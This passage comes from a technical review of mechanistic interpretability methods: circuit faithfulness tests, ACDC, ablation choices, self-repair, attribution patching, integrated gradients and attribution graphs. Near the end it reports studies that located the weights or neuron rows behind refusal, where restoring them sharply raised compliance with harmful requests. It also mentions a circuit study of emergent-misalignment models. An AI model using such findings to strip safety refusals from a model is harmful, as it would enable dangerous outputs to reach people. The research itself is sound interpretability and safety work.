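The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of everything outside it with an average over three-name sentences from the same template. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87% of the original. (Their ratio doesn't subtract the score of a fully ablated model, as the formula for circuit faithfulness given earlier does.)

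A smaller circuit, which left out the Negative Name Movers and some other heads, came within 0.1 of the full model, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. A high score therefore wasn't enough to tell which circuit was the better description. Wang and colleagues then ran a harder test, removing the same heads from each circuit and from the whole model and checking whether the circuit and the model still performed alike. The larger circuit passed when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, while the smaller one did not. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some for which the larger circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, nearly the whole logit difference.

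The circuit did predict one kind of mistake, since a model that relies on detecting a repeated name should make more errors when the other name is repeated too. Adding the sentence "Mary had a good day" raised the share of wrong answers from 0.7% to 23.4%, whereas an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. This is good evidence that the account of repetition is broadly right. The account is incomplete, since the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", which the circuit doesn't cover. The circuit also includes no neurons. The model could still do the task when Wang and colleagues removed any single MLP layer other than the first, but it failed when they removed all the later layers together.

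### Testing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated this kind of search with an algorithm called ACDC. It starts with the whole computational graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge it replaces the value passing along the edge with the value from a comparison sentence, runs the model, and measures how far the output probabilities are from those of the full model. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. If cutting the edge increases the divergence by less than a chosen threshold, the edge stays cut:

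D(full model, graph without the edge) − D(full model, graph with the edge) < threshold

On the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. On the name task it kept nine heads, all of which belong to Wang and colleagues' circuit. That run used a coarse graph that didn't separate each head's inputs, and it took eight minutes on one A100 GPU. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

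The computation required grows with the number of edges, and graphs of neurons have far more edges. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each layer, so a graph with an edge between every two neurons in different layers would have more than 600 million edges, even without separating token positions.

ACDC can also miss parts of a mechanism that has a spare. Suppose a network calculates

output = 1 − max(0, 1 − x − y)

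where x and y are both 1. The output is 1, and it stays at 1 if either input drops to 0. ACDC cuts whichever edge it tests first, because nothing changes, and then keeps the other because cutting both would lower the output to 0. The resulting circuit contains one input, chosen by the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this in a tiny transformer. ACDC also missed the Negative Name Movers unless they set the threshold very low, in which case it kept 443 edges and included heads that Wang and colleagues had not identified.

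### How the test changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Joseph Miller, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders compared seven published circuit studies and found that no two used the same ablation method. They then retested the name circuit, changing the details of the original test.

| Version of the test | Share of the logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
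| Original: average the heads outside the circuit, by token position | 87% |
| Cut edges outside the circuit instead of ablating heads | Substantially higher, with a median well over 100% when done by token position |
| Use values from single sentences instead of averages | Lower, though not by a statistically clear margin for edges |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
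| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Substantially higher |

The circuit Wang and colleagues proposed specifies connections, so the fairest way to test it is to cut edges. Ablating whole heads doesn't test those connections. A score well over 100% suggests that the circuit leaves out something that normally weakens the model's preference for the right name.

The order of averaging matters. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. The model's average is 2.25 and the circuit's is 2, so the circuit recovers 89%. But calculating the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. In the real data, some prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

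The type of ablation can reverse the conclusion about a circuit. In another model, a circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays scored 0% when the patched-in values came from an athlete in a different sport. Those values pushed the model towards a wrong answer, whereas with values averaged over athletes, even a fully ablated model guessed correctly about a third of the time.

Miller and colleagues also examined a tiny transformer whose program they knew because it had been compiled from code instead of trained. One of its edges carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. Setting the edge to zero removes this information and breaks the program, but patching in the value from another input changes nothing. The edge therefore belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation. Conmy and colleagues had searched with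 one method and scored the results against a correct circuit defined by the other. Once Miller and colleagues matched the methods and made all the algorithms work on edges, all three search algorithms they tested recovered the circuit perfectly.

For the name task, zero ablation tests how the model produces a name at all, while mean ablation over three-name sentences tests how it chooses between names. A gradient graph could disagree with the 87% circuit simply because the two measure different things.

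### When other parts compensate

Wang and colleagues were surprised to find that ablating all three Name Movers together reduced the logit difference by only 5%. Other heads had compensated, including eight that they named Backup Name Mover Heads, and one of the Negative Name Movers had begun to promote the right answer. This ablation alone would have made the Name Movers look nearly irrelevant.

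They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off parts of a network at random and so would favour networks with spares. But in *The Hydra Effect*, Thomas McGrath and colleagues at Google DeepMind found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They ablated whole layers on 1,209 prompts about facts. When they removed an attention layer, the effect of a later attention layer often grew. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

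Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads, ordinary text and several families of models. They measured self-repair as the difference between a head's direct effect on the correct token's logit and the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied widely from token to token, and sometimes ablating a helpful head improved the prediction.

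Some of this repair involves no spare mechanism at all. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream vector shorter, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and magnifies everything that remains. Ignoring other responses, with S and S′ for the divisor before and after ablation, the change in the logit is

(S/S′ − 1) × original logit − (S/S′) × head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. Ablating the head then changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so rescaling alone offsets almost two fifths of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for up to about 30% of self-repair on average, though they treat the figure as a rough indication.

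Neurons also make up for part of a removed head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this compensation, but that they differ between prompts. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the most important neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

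Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair doesn't have to prevent researchers from finding circuits, because the most important components usually still stand out. That is reasonable for large effects, but repair can be almost total on a narrow task, as the Name Movers show. Repair can also make the effect of ablating a neuron smaller than the direct effect shown in a graph. If an arrow gives a neuron's direct effect as 0.5 and ablation shows a drop of 0.2, the difference doesn't make the arrow wrong, because the arrow describes what the neuron contributed in the original run and the ablation describes how the network performs without it.

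### Values the network never produces

Ablation can also put a network into a state that no input would cause. In one case, Rushing and Nanda found that setting a head to zero raised the right token's logit even though the head had been pushing it up. The head was in the last layer, where only normalisation could have caused this. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalisation divisor fixed. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) instead flags patched values that lie far from those a component normally takes. The check is based on a 2025 paper that found that some large patching effects come from circuits the model never uses on ordinary inputs.

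Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described a subtler version of the problem that arises when researchers patch a subspace, which is one or more directions that can each combine many neurons. Suppose part of a network computes two numbers, p and q. The first, p, is 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, but nothing downstream uses it. The network's output does depend on q, but q is 0 on every sentence. Replacing the singular pair (1, 0) with the plural pair (−1, 0) therefore has no effect.

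Patching only the sum p + q leaves the difference p − q unchanged. On a singular sentence, the sum changes from 1 to −1 while the difference stays at 1, so p = 0 and q = −1. The output falls by 1, as it would if the patch had changed the subject's number where the network stores it, but the patch actually used the information in p to activate q, a pathway that is dormant on every real input. Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. They argued that researchers need further evidence before believing the results of subspace patching, though they didn't reject the method.

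Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their subspaces. The arithmetic above shows that a dormant pathway can produce a convincing result. It doesn't show how often this happens in trained models, or that every such case is a mistake. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction with the largest effect. A graph of single neurons uses directions the network already has, and in the example, patching p or q alone would correctly show no effect.

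### Stricter tests

The tests so far mostly show whether a component matters. Interchange interventions, which Atticus Geiger and colleagues proposed in 2021, can also test what it represents. Researchers first use a hypothesis about what the component represents to predict how patching it should change the output. If the output changes in some other way, the hypothesis fails, even if the component is important.

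Wang and colleagues used such swaps to test whether the S-Inhibition Heads pass on the repeated name itself or its position among the first two names. They ran the model on the original sentence, in which the second name is repeated, but replaced these heads' outputs with those from altered sentences.

| Source of the heads' outputs | Repeated name | Its first position | Average logit difference |
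|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John; John gave | John | second | 3.55 |
| John and Mary; Mary gave | Mary | second | 1.77 |
| John and Mary; John gave | John | first | −0.99 |
| Mary and John; Mary gave | Mary | first | −3.16 |

Changing the position alone makes the model prefer the wrong name, while changing the name only weakens its preference for the right one. The heads therefore carry information about both.

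Causal scrubbing, a method from Redwood Research (2022), tests a hypothesis about which paths in a network matter and what each node computes. Researchers randomly replace activations with others that should be equivalent under the hypothesis, then check whether the output stays the same. In Miller and colleagues' example, if a node only detects whether a number is even, replacing its activation on one even number with its activation on another should make no difference. If performance falls, researchers count the hypothesis as failed, even if the circuit contains all the right heads.

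The S-Inhibition data allow a partial test of this kind. If these heads carried only position information, replacing their outputs with those from sentences that have random names in the same positions should leave the logit difference at 3.55. It fell to 2.45, so the hypothesis fails. A full scrub makes such replacements separately on every path from input to output, which is often impractical because there are so many paths.

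### Intervention methods in 2025 and 2026

Most methods for finding circuits still build on activation patching, according to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), although some newer ones instead trace the flow of information in a single run. *MechRL* (2026) replaces ACDC's fixed procedure with a learned policy for removing edges from GPT-2 small. The same policy found faithful circuits for twelve behaviours and also worked on one it had not been trained on. But its training reward was a faithfulness score from patching, so the choice of comparison input still influences which circuit it finds. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reduces this dependence on the comparison input by proving that a circuit stays faithful for every patched value within a stated range.

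Activation patching can show definitively that setting a unit's value changed the output, but not what role the unit plays in the intact network. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says patching allows "definitive causal claims", which is too strong for claims about a unit's role. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets a better standard: patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, a simpler replacement circuit should preserve it, and the effect should carry over to new examples.

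Researchers now also use these methods to study safety. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tests three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, each trained on a different kind of harmful advice, to see whether attention heads found in one copy have the same effect in the others. It uses separate prompts to find the heads and to test them, which guards against a circuit that works only on the prompts used to find it. However, the final test has only nine prompts.

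## Estimating interventions with gradients

Patching every neuron in a large model takes too many runs to be practical. For a single 1,024-token prompt, Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neuron values to test (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, *AtP*, 2024). Attribution patching uses two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effect of patching each value. Neel Nanda described the method under that name in 2022, though other researchers had already used similar formulas to decide which parts of a network to prune.

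### A straight-line estimate of patching

Let a be a unit's value on the original input, a′ its value on the comparison input, and m(a) the model's performance as a function of that one value. Patching measures m(a′) − m(a). Taylor's theorem writes this difference as a series:

m(a′) − m(a) = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a + ½ (a′ − a)² · ∂²m/∂a² + higher-order terms

Attribution patching keeps only the first term:

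estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

The two runs give a and a′ for every unit, and the backward pass gives every slope, ∂m/∂a. If a′ is zero, the estimate becomes −a · ∂m/∂a, so an activation-times-gradient score for the output, with its sign reversed, is an attribution patching estimate of the effect of zero ablation. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, made the same point about a network's inputs.

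The estimate is exact if performance changes at a constant rate from a to a′, even if the network is nonlinear elsewhere. Otherwise, the error depends on the size of the change and how much the slope varies between a and a′. For example, if m = a² and a = 1, the slope is 2. Moving to a′ = 2 raises m by 3 while the estimate is 2, an error of 1, and moving to a′ = 3 raises m by 8 while the estimate is 4, an error of 4. Doubling the change quadruples the error, as the second term of the series predicts.

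Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, found that the curvature comes mainly from the network downstream of the neuron rather than from the neuron's own activation function. Across three families of models, the curvature of the whole path to the output was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with local curvature alone produced errors above 750%, which is worse than no correction.

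Measuring a neuron after its nonlinearity, as neuron graphs do, still helps. Kramár and colleagues chose this position because it makes performance a more linear function of the neuron's value. Zhang and Wang report that adding the second term of the series reduced errors by 56–67% for neurons measured before the nonlinearity but by only 2–7% for those measured after it. They take this as a sign that the later position is nearly linear, although a small improvement doesn't prove that the original error was small.

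### From units to edges

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to single connections and named the result edge attribution patching. A node v reads the sum of what earlier nodes have written to the residual stream. Replacing only node u's contribution changes v's input by z′ − z, where z and z′ are u's outputs on the two prompts. This gives

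effect of edge u → v ≈ (z′ − z) · ∂m/∂(input of v)

The derivative includes everything v affects downstream, but none of u's other routes. In the earlier example, y = 3A + B + C and C = −A. Changing A from 2 to 0 changes y by −6 through the edge from A to y and by +2 through the edge from A to C. These add up to −4, A's total effect, and both estimates are exact because the example is linear. An edge weight in an attribution graph usually measures the source's influence on the target itself instead, so finding the effect on the output takes a further step.

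Syed and colleagues scored every edge, kept the highest-scoring ones and compared them with circuits found by hand for three tasks: choosing the right name, completing a span of years with a later year, and completing the documentation of a Python function. On two of the three, the scores ranked the hand-found edges higher than ACDC did, even though ACDC actually patches edges instead of estimating the effect. On the third, ACDC did better when it measured effects with KL divergence.

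Edge attribution patching can't use the KL divergence between the patched and the original model as its measure. The divergence is zero before any patching and can't go below zero, so the starting point is a minimum. Every gradient there is zero, and the method would score every edge as unimportant.

The individual estimates were poor. Syed and colleagues compared them with real patching on the documentation task and found an R² of 0.27, so the estimates explained about a quarter of the variation in the real effects. The line of best fit had a slope of 0.531, which they took to mean that the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. But an ordinary regression with a correlation this weak gives a slope of about 0.52 (the square root of 0.27) even when both sets of scores have the same spread. The slope is therefore better evidence of scatter than of a consistent overestimate.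 The largest outliers were real overestimates, because performance rose steeply at first as the edge's value moved towards the comparison value, then levelled off.

### Two neurons that do the same job

A gradient can be zero for a unit that the output depends on. If y = min(1, A) and A = 2, a small change in A leaves y at 1, so the estimated effect of removing A is zero, but setting A to 0 lowers y by 1.

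Redundancy causes a different problem. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrated it with a network that amounts to

y = min(1, A + B), with A = B = 1

This is the same function for which ACDC kept only one of two inputs. Removing either input alone doesn't change y, but removing both lowers it to 0. Here A + B is 2, so the gradients of y with respect to A and B are both zero. These gradients correctly predict the effect of removing either neuron alone, but testing one neuron at a time, by gradient or by removal, doesn't show that y depends on the pair.

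Integrated gradients, a method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, averages the slope over a path instead of taking it at one point. The path is a straight line from a chosen baseline x′ to the actual values x:

attribution to unit i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line from x′ to x

With a baseline of zero, A and B both equal t as t goes from 0 to 1, and y = min(1, 2t). The slope with respect to each neuron is 1 until t reaches 0.5 and zero after that, so it averages 0.5 and each neuron gets an attribution of 0.5. The attributions sum to 1, the difference between y at the actual values and y at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that integrated gradients always has this conservation property for networks built from the usual components.

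The different answers belong to different questions:

| Question about y = min(1, A + B) at A = B = 1 | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| How fast does y change as this neuron changes slightly? | 0 | 0 |
| How far does y fall if this neuron goes to 0 and the other stays at 1? | 0 | 0 |
| How far does y fall if this neuron goes to 0 when the other is already at 0? | 1 | 1 |
| What does integrated gradients assign it, with both baselines at 0? | 0.5 | 0.5 |
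| What does integrated gradients assign it, with both baselines at 0.5? | 0 | 0 |

No removal in this example lowers y by 0.5, so each neuron's attribution of 0.5 is a share of a joint effect rather than the effect of removing that neuron. The function y = (A + B)/2 gives the same attributions at A = B = 1, but there removing either neuron does lower y by 0.5. Integrated gradients from zero therefore can't distinguish two neurons that back each other up from two that contribute independently. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2024. As Arora and colleagues summarise it in *Matryoshka attribution*, a method that satisfies both conservation and linearity can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model behaves when its input changes locally.

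The last row of the table shows that the attributions depend on the baseline. When A and B are both 0.5 at baseline, y is already 1, so there is no difference in y to divide between them. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing a baseline by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?" They used a blank background for images of handwritten digits, and either the usual frequencies of the four bases or shuffled copies of each sequence for DNA.

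The path is also a choice. Suppose again that y = min(1, A + B), but the path raises A from 0 to 1 before it raises B. This assigns 1 to A and 0 to B. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line as the only single path that always treats interchangeable units alike, but they concede that averaging over several paths can also satisfy their requirements. For min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients assigns 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, while averaging over the two orders of raising the inputs assigns ½ to each. They call the preference between these results "somewhat subjective". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that every proof that singles out integrated gradients fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

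DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, needs only one backward pass. It replaces each slope with the output's difference from its baseline divided by the input's difference from its baseline. In the example, y differs by 1 and A + B differs by 2, so the ratio is 0.5 and each neuron again gets 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that such ratios don't obey the chain rule in general, so two networks computing the same function could give their inputs different attributions. This objection is weaker for a neuron graph, which should differ between networks that reach the same output by different internal routes.

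### Paths through inputs and activations

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined integrated gradients with edge attribution patching and called the result EAP-IG. They blend the token embeddings of the two prompts in five steps, calculate the gradients on each blended input, and use the average:

effect of edge u → v ≈ (z′ − z) · average of ∂m/∂(input of v) over the blended inputs

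This also makes KL divergence usable, because the blended inputs lie away from the minimum where every gradient is zero.

Marks and colleagues instead moved the internal activations along a straight line. The two paths can give different answers. Suppose a neuron computes u = x² and the output is y = u², and x goes from 0 to 1. The true change in y is 1. If u moves in equal steps, the slope 2u averages 1 and the estimate is exact. If x moves in equal steps, u stays small for longer, so the slope averages 2/3 and the estimate is too low. Activation paths need a separate series of runs for each layer, so deeper models require more runs. Hanna and colleagues found that the two versions produced circuits of similar faithfulness. Averaging the gradients from the two original prompts worked about as well, except on subject-verb agreement.

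Their main test used six tasks on GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges between its attention heads and MLP layers. They built circuits of 30 to 2,000 edges from each set of scores, patched all the other edges, and measured the circuits' faithfulness.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | Plain edge attribution patching found nothing faithful below 1,000 edges, far behind EAP-IG |
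| Naming the country of a capital | EAP-IG led by at least 0.2 at every size |
| Completing a later year | EAP-IG led by about 0.1 in small circuits |
| Naming a word's category | With KL divergence, EAP-IG was fully faithful at 2,000 edges, and the plain method was halfway there |
| Choosing a pronoun for a profession | Both trailed real patching up to 500 edges, but passed 0.8 |
| Choosing the right name | With logit difference, both levelled off at 0.6, while real patching soon passed 0.8 |

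EAP-IG's advantage came from doing better among roughly the top 50 edges, not from more accurate estimates overall. Its scores had a correlation above 0.8 with real patching on every task, always higher than the plain method's, but its average error was not consistently lower, and its ranking of all the edges agreed less well with the ranking from patching. A few of the top edges can determine whether a circuit works at all. On subject-verb agreement, the plain method missed the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer, and the rest of the circuit was useless without it.

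For the same reason, resemblance to a known circuit is weak evidence that a circuit is faithful. The smallest circuit that Hanna and colleagues found with the plain method that contained at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found name circuit had a faithfulness of 0%. The corresponding circuit for years reached 51%. EAP-IG doesn't fully solve the problem, and the circuits it finds can change with the sample of prompts.

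### The two corrections in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues traced many of attribution patching's misses to two causes, and their variant AtP\* corrects for each. The first is saturated attention: the function that produces a head's attention weights flattens out when one position gets nearly all the attention. Suppose a head chooses between two positions, and the first scores 6 higher than the second. The first position's weight is then about 0.998, and its slope with respect to the score difference is only 0.0025. If patching reverses the scores, changing the difference to −6, the straight-line estimate is that the weight falls by 0.03, when it actually falls by 0.995.

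AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only from there to the output. Doing this for all heads takes less computation than two extra runs of the model. It corrects only the first nonlinear step, and the rest of the path is still a linear approximation.

The second cause is cancellation between a unit's direct and indirect effects. Suppose the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by about 4%, giving −5, the estimated total is zero. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves only the direct effect of 5.

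If the network has four layers, the unit is in the first, and its whole indirect effect passes through the third, the blocked passes give 0, 0, 5 and 0. The formula divides their sum by the number of layers minus one, giving 5/3, or about 1.7. This is more than eight times the true total of 0.2, but it keeps the unit on the list of candidates.

Kramár and colleagues tested this on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, they patched values from a prompt about Beijing into a prompt asking which country Barcelona is in. Two of the neurons that the second correction did most to recover had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which fits the explanation. A third had no direct effect on the output, so its indirect effects must have cancelled in some other way.

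Kramár and colleagues measured success by the number of runs needed to find and confirm the units with the largest effects. Attribution patching outperformed all the other shortcuts they tried, and AtP\* outperformed attribution patching on single pairs of prompts. Cancellations tended not to recur across larger sets of prompts, so they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons in that setting. These tests assessed only rankings, and they say explicitly that they present no evidence on how closely the estimated effect sizes match the real ones.

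Researchers can use attribution patching to pick the top candidates and then actually patch those units, which removes false positives but not false negatives. To check for false negatives, they can patch random groups of the remaining units and use statistics to bound the largest effect the method could have missed. This makes attribution patching a good way to select units for testing. A graph that labels its arrows with attribution patching's estimates relies more heavily on their accuracy.

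### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang measured effect sizes directly on 14 combinations of models and tasks. For the five components with the largest real effects, they divided attribution patching's average error by the range of real effects. The results ran from 7.41% to 68.65%. The lowest figure is doubtful because its task requires two-digit years to be single tokens, and that model's tokenizer splits them. The next lowest is 14.80%.

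They also tested a correction that adds the second term of the Taylor series. It needs one more backward pass and can be split into steps for large changes.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, right name | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% | 3.30% |
| Pythia 410M, right name | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% | 17.26% |
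| Pythia 410M, facts | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% | 63.91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, right name | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% | too expensive |
| Llama 3.1 8B, facts | 53.19% | 50.50% | 48.69% | too expensive |

The one-step correction made the estimates worse for the smaller Pythia model on the names task, where the change was so large that the higher-order terms dominated. Nothing helped much on the facts task, where the comparison prompts replaced one token with a random one, a cruder change than swapping names.

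The errors on facts are puzzling. Unlike in the example with A and B, integrated gradients moved one component at a time in these tests and held the others fixed. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the estimate should then equal the real patching effect, given enough steps. An error of 63.91% after ten steps means either that ten steps missed abrupt changes, or that the estimate and the patching experiment measured slightly different quantities.

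In GPT-2 small, for example, a layer 4 head in the name circuit had the seventh-largest effect under real patching. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th, so a circuit built from its top 20 heads would leave this one out. The second-order correction moved it up to 12th.

The second term can also help identify components with large errors. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate and flag a component if the ratio exceeds 0.3. On Pythia 410M, this flagged 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but it also flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flagged ones had errors that large.

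### Learning the scores

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, gives these methods a common test. Arora and colleagues describe its circuit track as 12 model-task pairs, covering four models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B and tasks such as choosing the right name, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Each method ranks the components or edges. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 100%, patches the rest, and measures the area under the curve of circuit faithfulness against the share kept.

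Matryoshka attribution, which Arora and colleagues published in September 2026, led the public leaderboard with an average of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. It learns a score for each component by training, starting from zero. At each step, the algorithm picks a random budget k and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. A component with a weight of 0.8 keeps 80% of its own value and takes the other 20% from the comparison input. The algorithm then runs the model and adjusts the scores to favour the original answer. Because k varies, the same scores have to work for circuits of every size.

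The method is closely related to the gradient methods. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent from zero, its expected scores match a version of integrated gradients between the two inputs that weights some parts of the path more than others. Further training can then move the scores away from these values, based on how combinations of components perform.

A circuit that performed exactly like the full model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 doesn't mean that the circuits match the model closely. Scores above 1 are possible only because circuit faithfulness can exceed 1. The area also depends mostly on large circuits. Even a random ranking gets about 0.25 just from the rise to full performance between 50% and 100% of the components.

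Arora and colleagues therefore added a measure of how often small circuits still prefer the original answer. Integrated gradients was much more competitive on this measure. Matryoshka attribution was ahead or close behind, depending on whether the units were neurons, features or larger components. Training it more on small budgets put it ahead of integrated gradients but lowered its benchmark score somewhat. The learned rankings and the weaker gradient rankings largely agreed about attention heads but disagreed about MLP layers, which is also relevant to neuron graphs.

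The same method can select weights instead of activations. Arora and colleagues used it to look for the weight differences between Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-trained version that make the latter refuse harmful requests. Restoring the 1% of weights with the highest learned scores to their values before instruction training raised a measure of compliance with such requests from 2.6 to 84.0, while the model's score for following instructions fell from 74.7 to 71.7. Restoring weights chosen with a form of integrated gradients raised compliance only to 59.5 and cut the instruction score to 47.5. The learned scores separated refusal from general ability much better, but they had to be trained for that purpose.

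### Zeroing neuron rows in five models

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) tested importance scores on a larger scale by removing parts of five models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Their unit, a neuron row, is one row of a weight matrix in an attention or MLP layer. A neuron row isn't always a neuron in the usual sense, because some rows feed a single MLP neuron while others write to one dimension of the residual stream.

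They ranked the rows of each model with seven methods, using 128 short passages from Wikipedia. They then zeroed either the least or the most important rows, without any retraining, and measured perplexity on other passages. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, with 1 as a perfect score. A good ranking should leave perplexity low when the least important rows go, and raise it sharply when the most important ones go. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B with 30% of the rows zeroed:

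| Ranking method | Agreement between rankings from 8 and 128 passages | Perplexity without the lowest-ranked rows | Perplexity without the highest-ranked rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 97.8 | 1.40 million |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830.4 | 8.32 million |
| Both combined | 0.945 | 66.1 | 1.54 million |
| Average activation | 0.994 | 139,874 | 930,749 |
| Wanda (weight size × typical input size) | 0.9998 | 360,083 | 976,078 |

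Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and RelP, a related method used for neuron graphs, both change the rules of the backward pass. Both gradient-based rankings were far better than the others at finding rows that could be removed without much harm to the model. The most reproducible rankings were the worst at this, so getting the same ranking from new data is no evidence that it is right.

Zeroing so many rows puts a model into states that training never produced. Eswar and colleagues reply that removing equal numbers of high- and low-ranked rows causes the same general damage, so subtracting one perplexity from the other cancels it. This works only if the general damage adds to the damage specific to the removed rows, which is doubtful when perplexities reach the millions.

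In a more informative control experiment, they zeroed as many rows in each layer as a method had selected, but chose them at random. With integrated gradients' layer counts, perplexity rose from 97.8 to 1,301, so its choice of rows within each layer mattered. With LRP's layer counts, perplexity fell from 830.4 to 459. At this setting, LRP's advantage over average activation and Wanda may come more from how many rows it selected in each layer than from which ones. Zeroing only the rows that both methods ranked in their lowest 30% gave the lowest perplexity, 10.7, though that set is necessarily smaller.

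Eswar and colleagues also used the scores to choose which rows to remove so that a model would refuse requests about hate and crime. Removing the rows chosen with either LRP or integrated gradients worked, though the two sets were largely different. Removing random rows from the same layers failed, so the choice of rows mattered, but more than one set worked.

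## Anthropic's attribution graphs and the model that stands in for the network

Gradient estimates are inaccurate when a unit's effect on the output is nonlinear. In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this problem by calculating their graphs on a replacement model, a simplified copy of the network in which one unit affects the next linearly on any given prompt. This makes the gradients exact for the replacement model, but the graph can still misdescribe the original network if the two models reach the same answer in different ways.

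Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models, on tasks including the question about Dallas. They treat each graph as a hypothesis to test on the original model, and report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Cross-layer transcoders

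Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Ameisen and colleagues use features as nodes. The features come from a transcoder, a second model trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input with only a few units active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Earlier work mostly used sparse autoencoders, which re-express the network's activity at a single point. To connect two of those features, researchers still had to account for the nonlinear MLP between them, which a transcoder replaces.

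Each feature has an encoder, which determines what it responds to, and a decoder, which is the vector it writes when active. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate decoder for the MLP at that layer and at every later one. The predicted output of the MLP at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = sum, over all features in layers 1 to ℓ, of activation × decoder for layer ℓ

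Training reduces the squared error of these predictions and penalises active features. For an 18-layer research model, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The one for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with about 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

### Fitting the replacement model to a prompt

To draw a graph for one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model:

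1. They run the original model and save its attention patterns and the numbers its normalisation steps divide by. The local model uses these saved values instead of calculating its own.
2. They replace each MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction.
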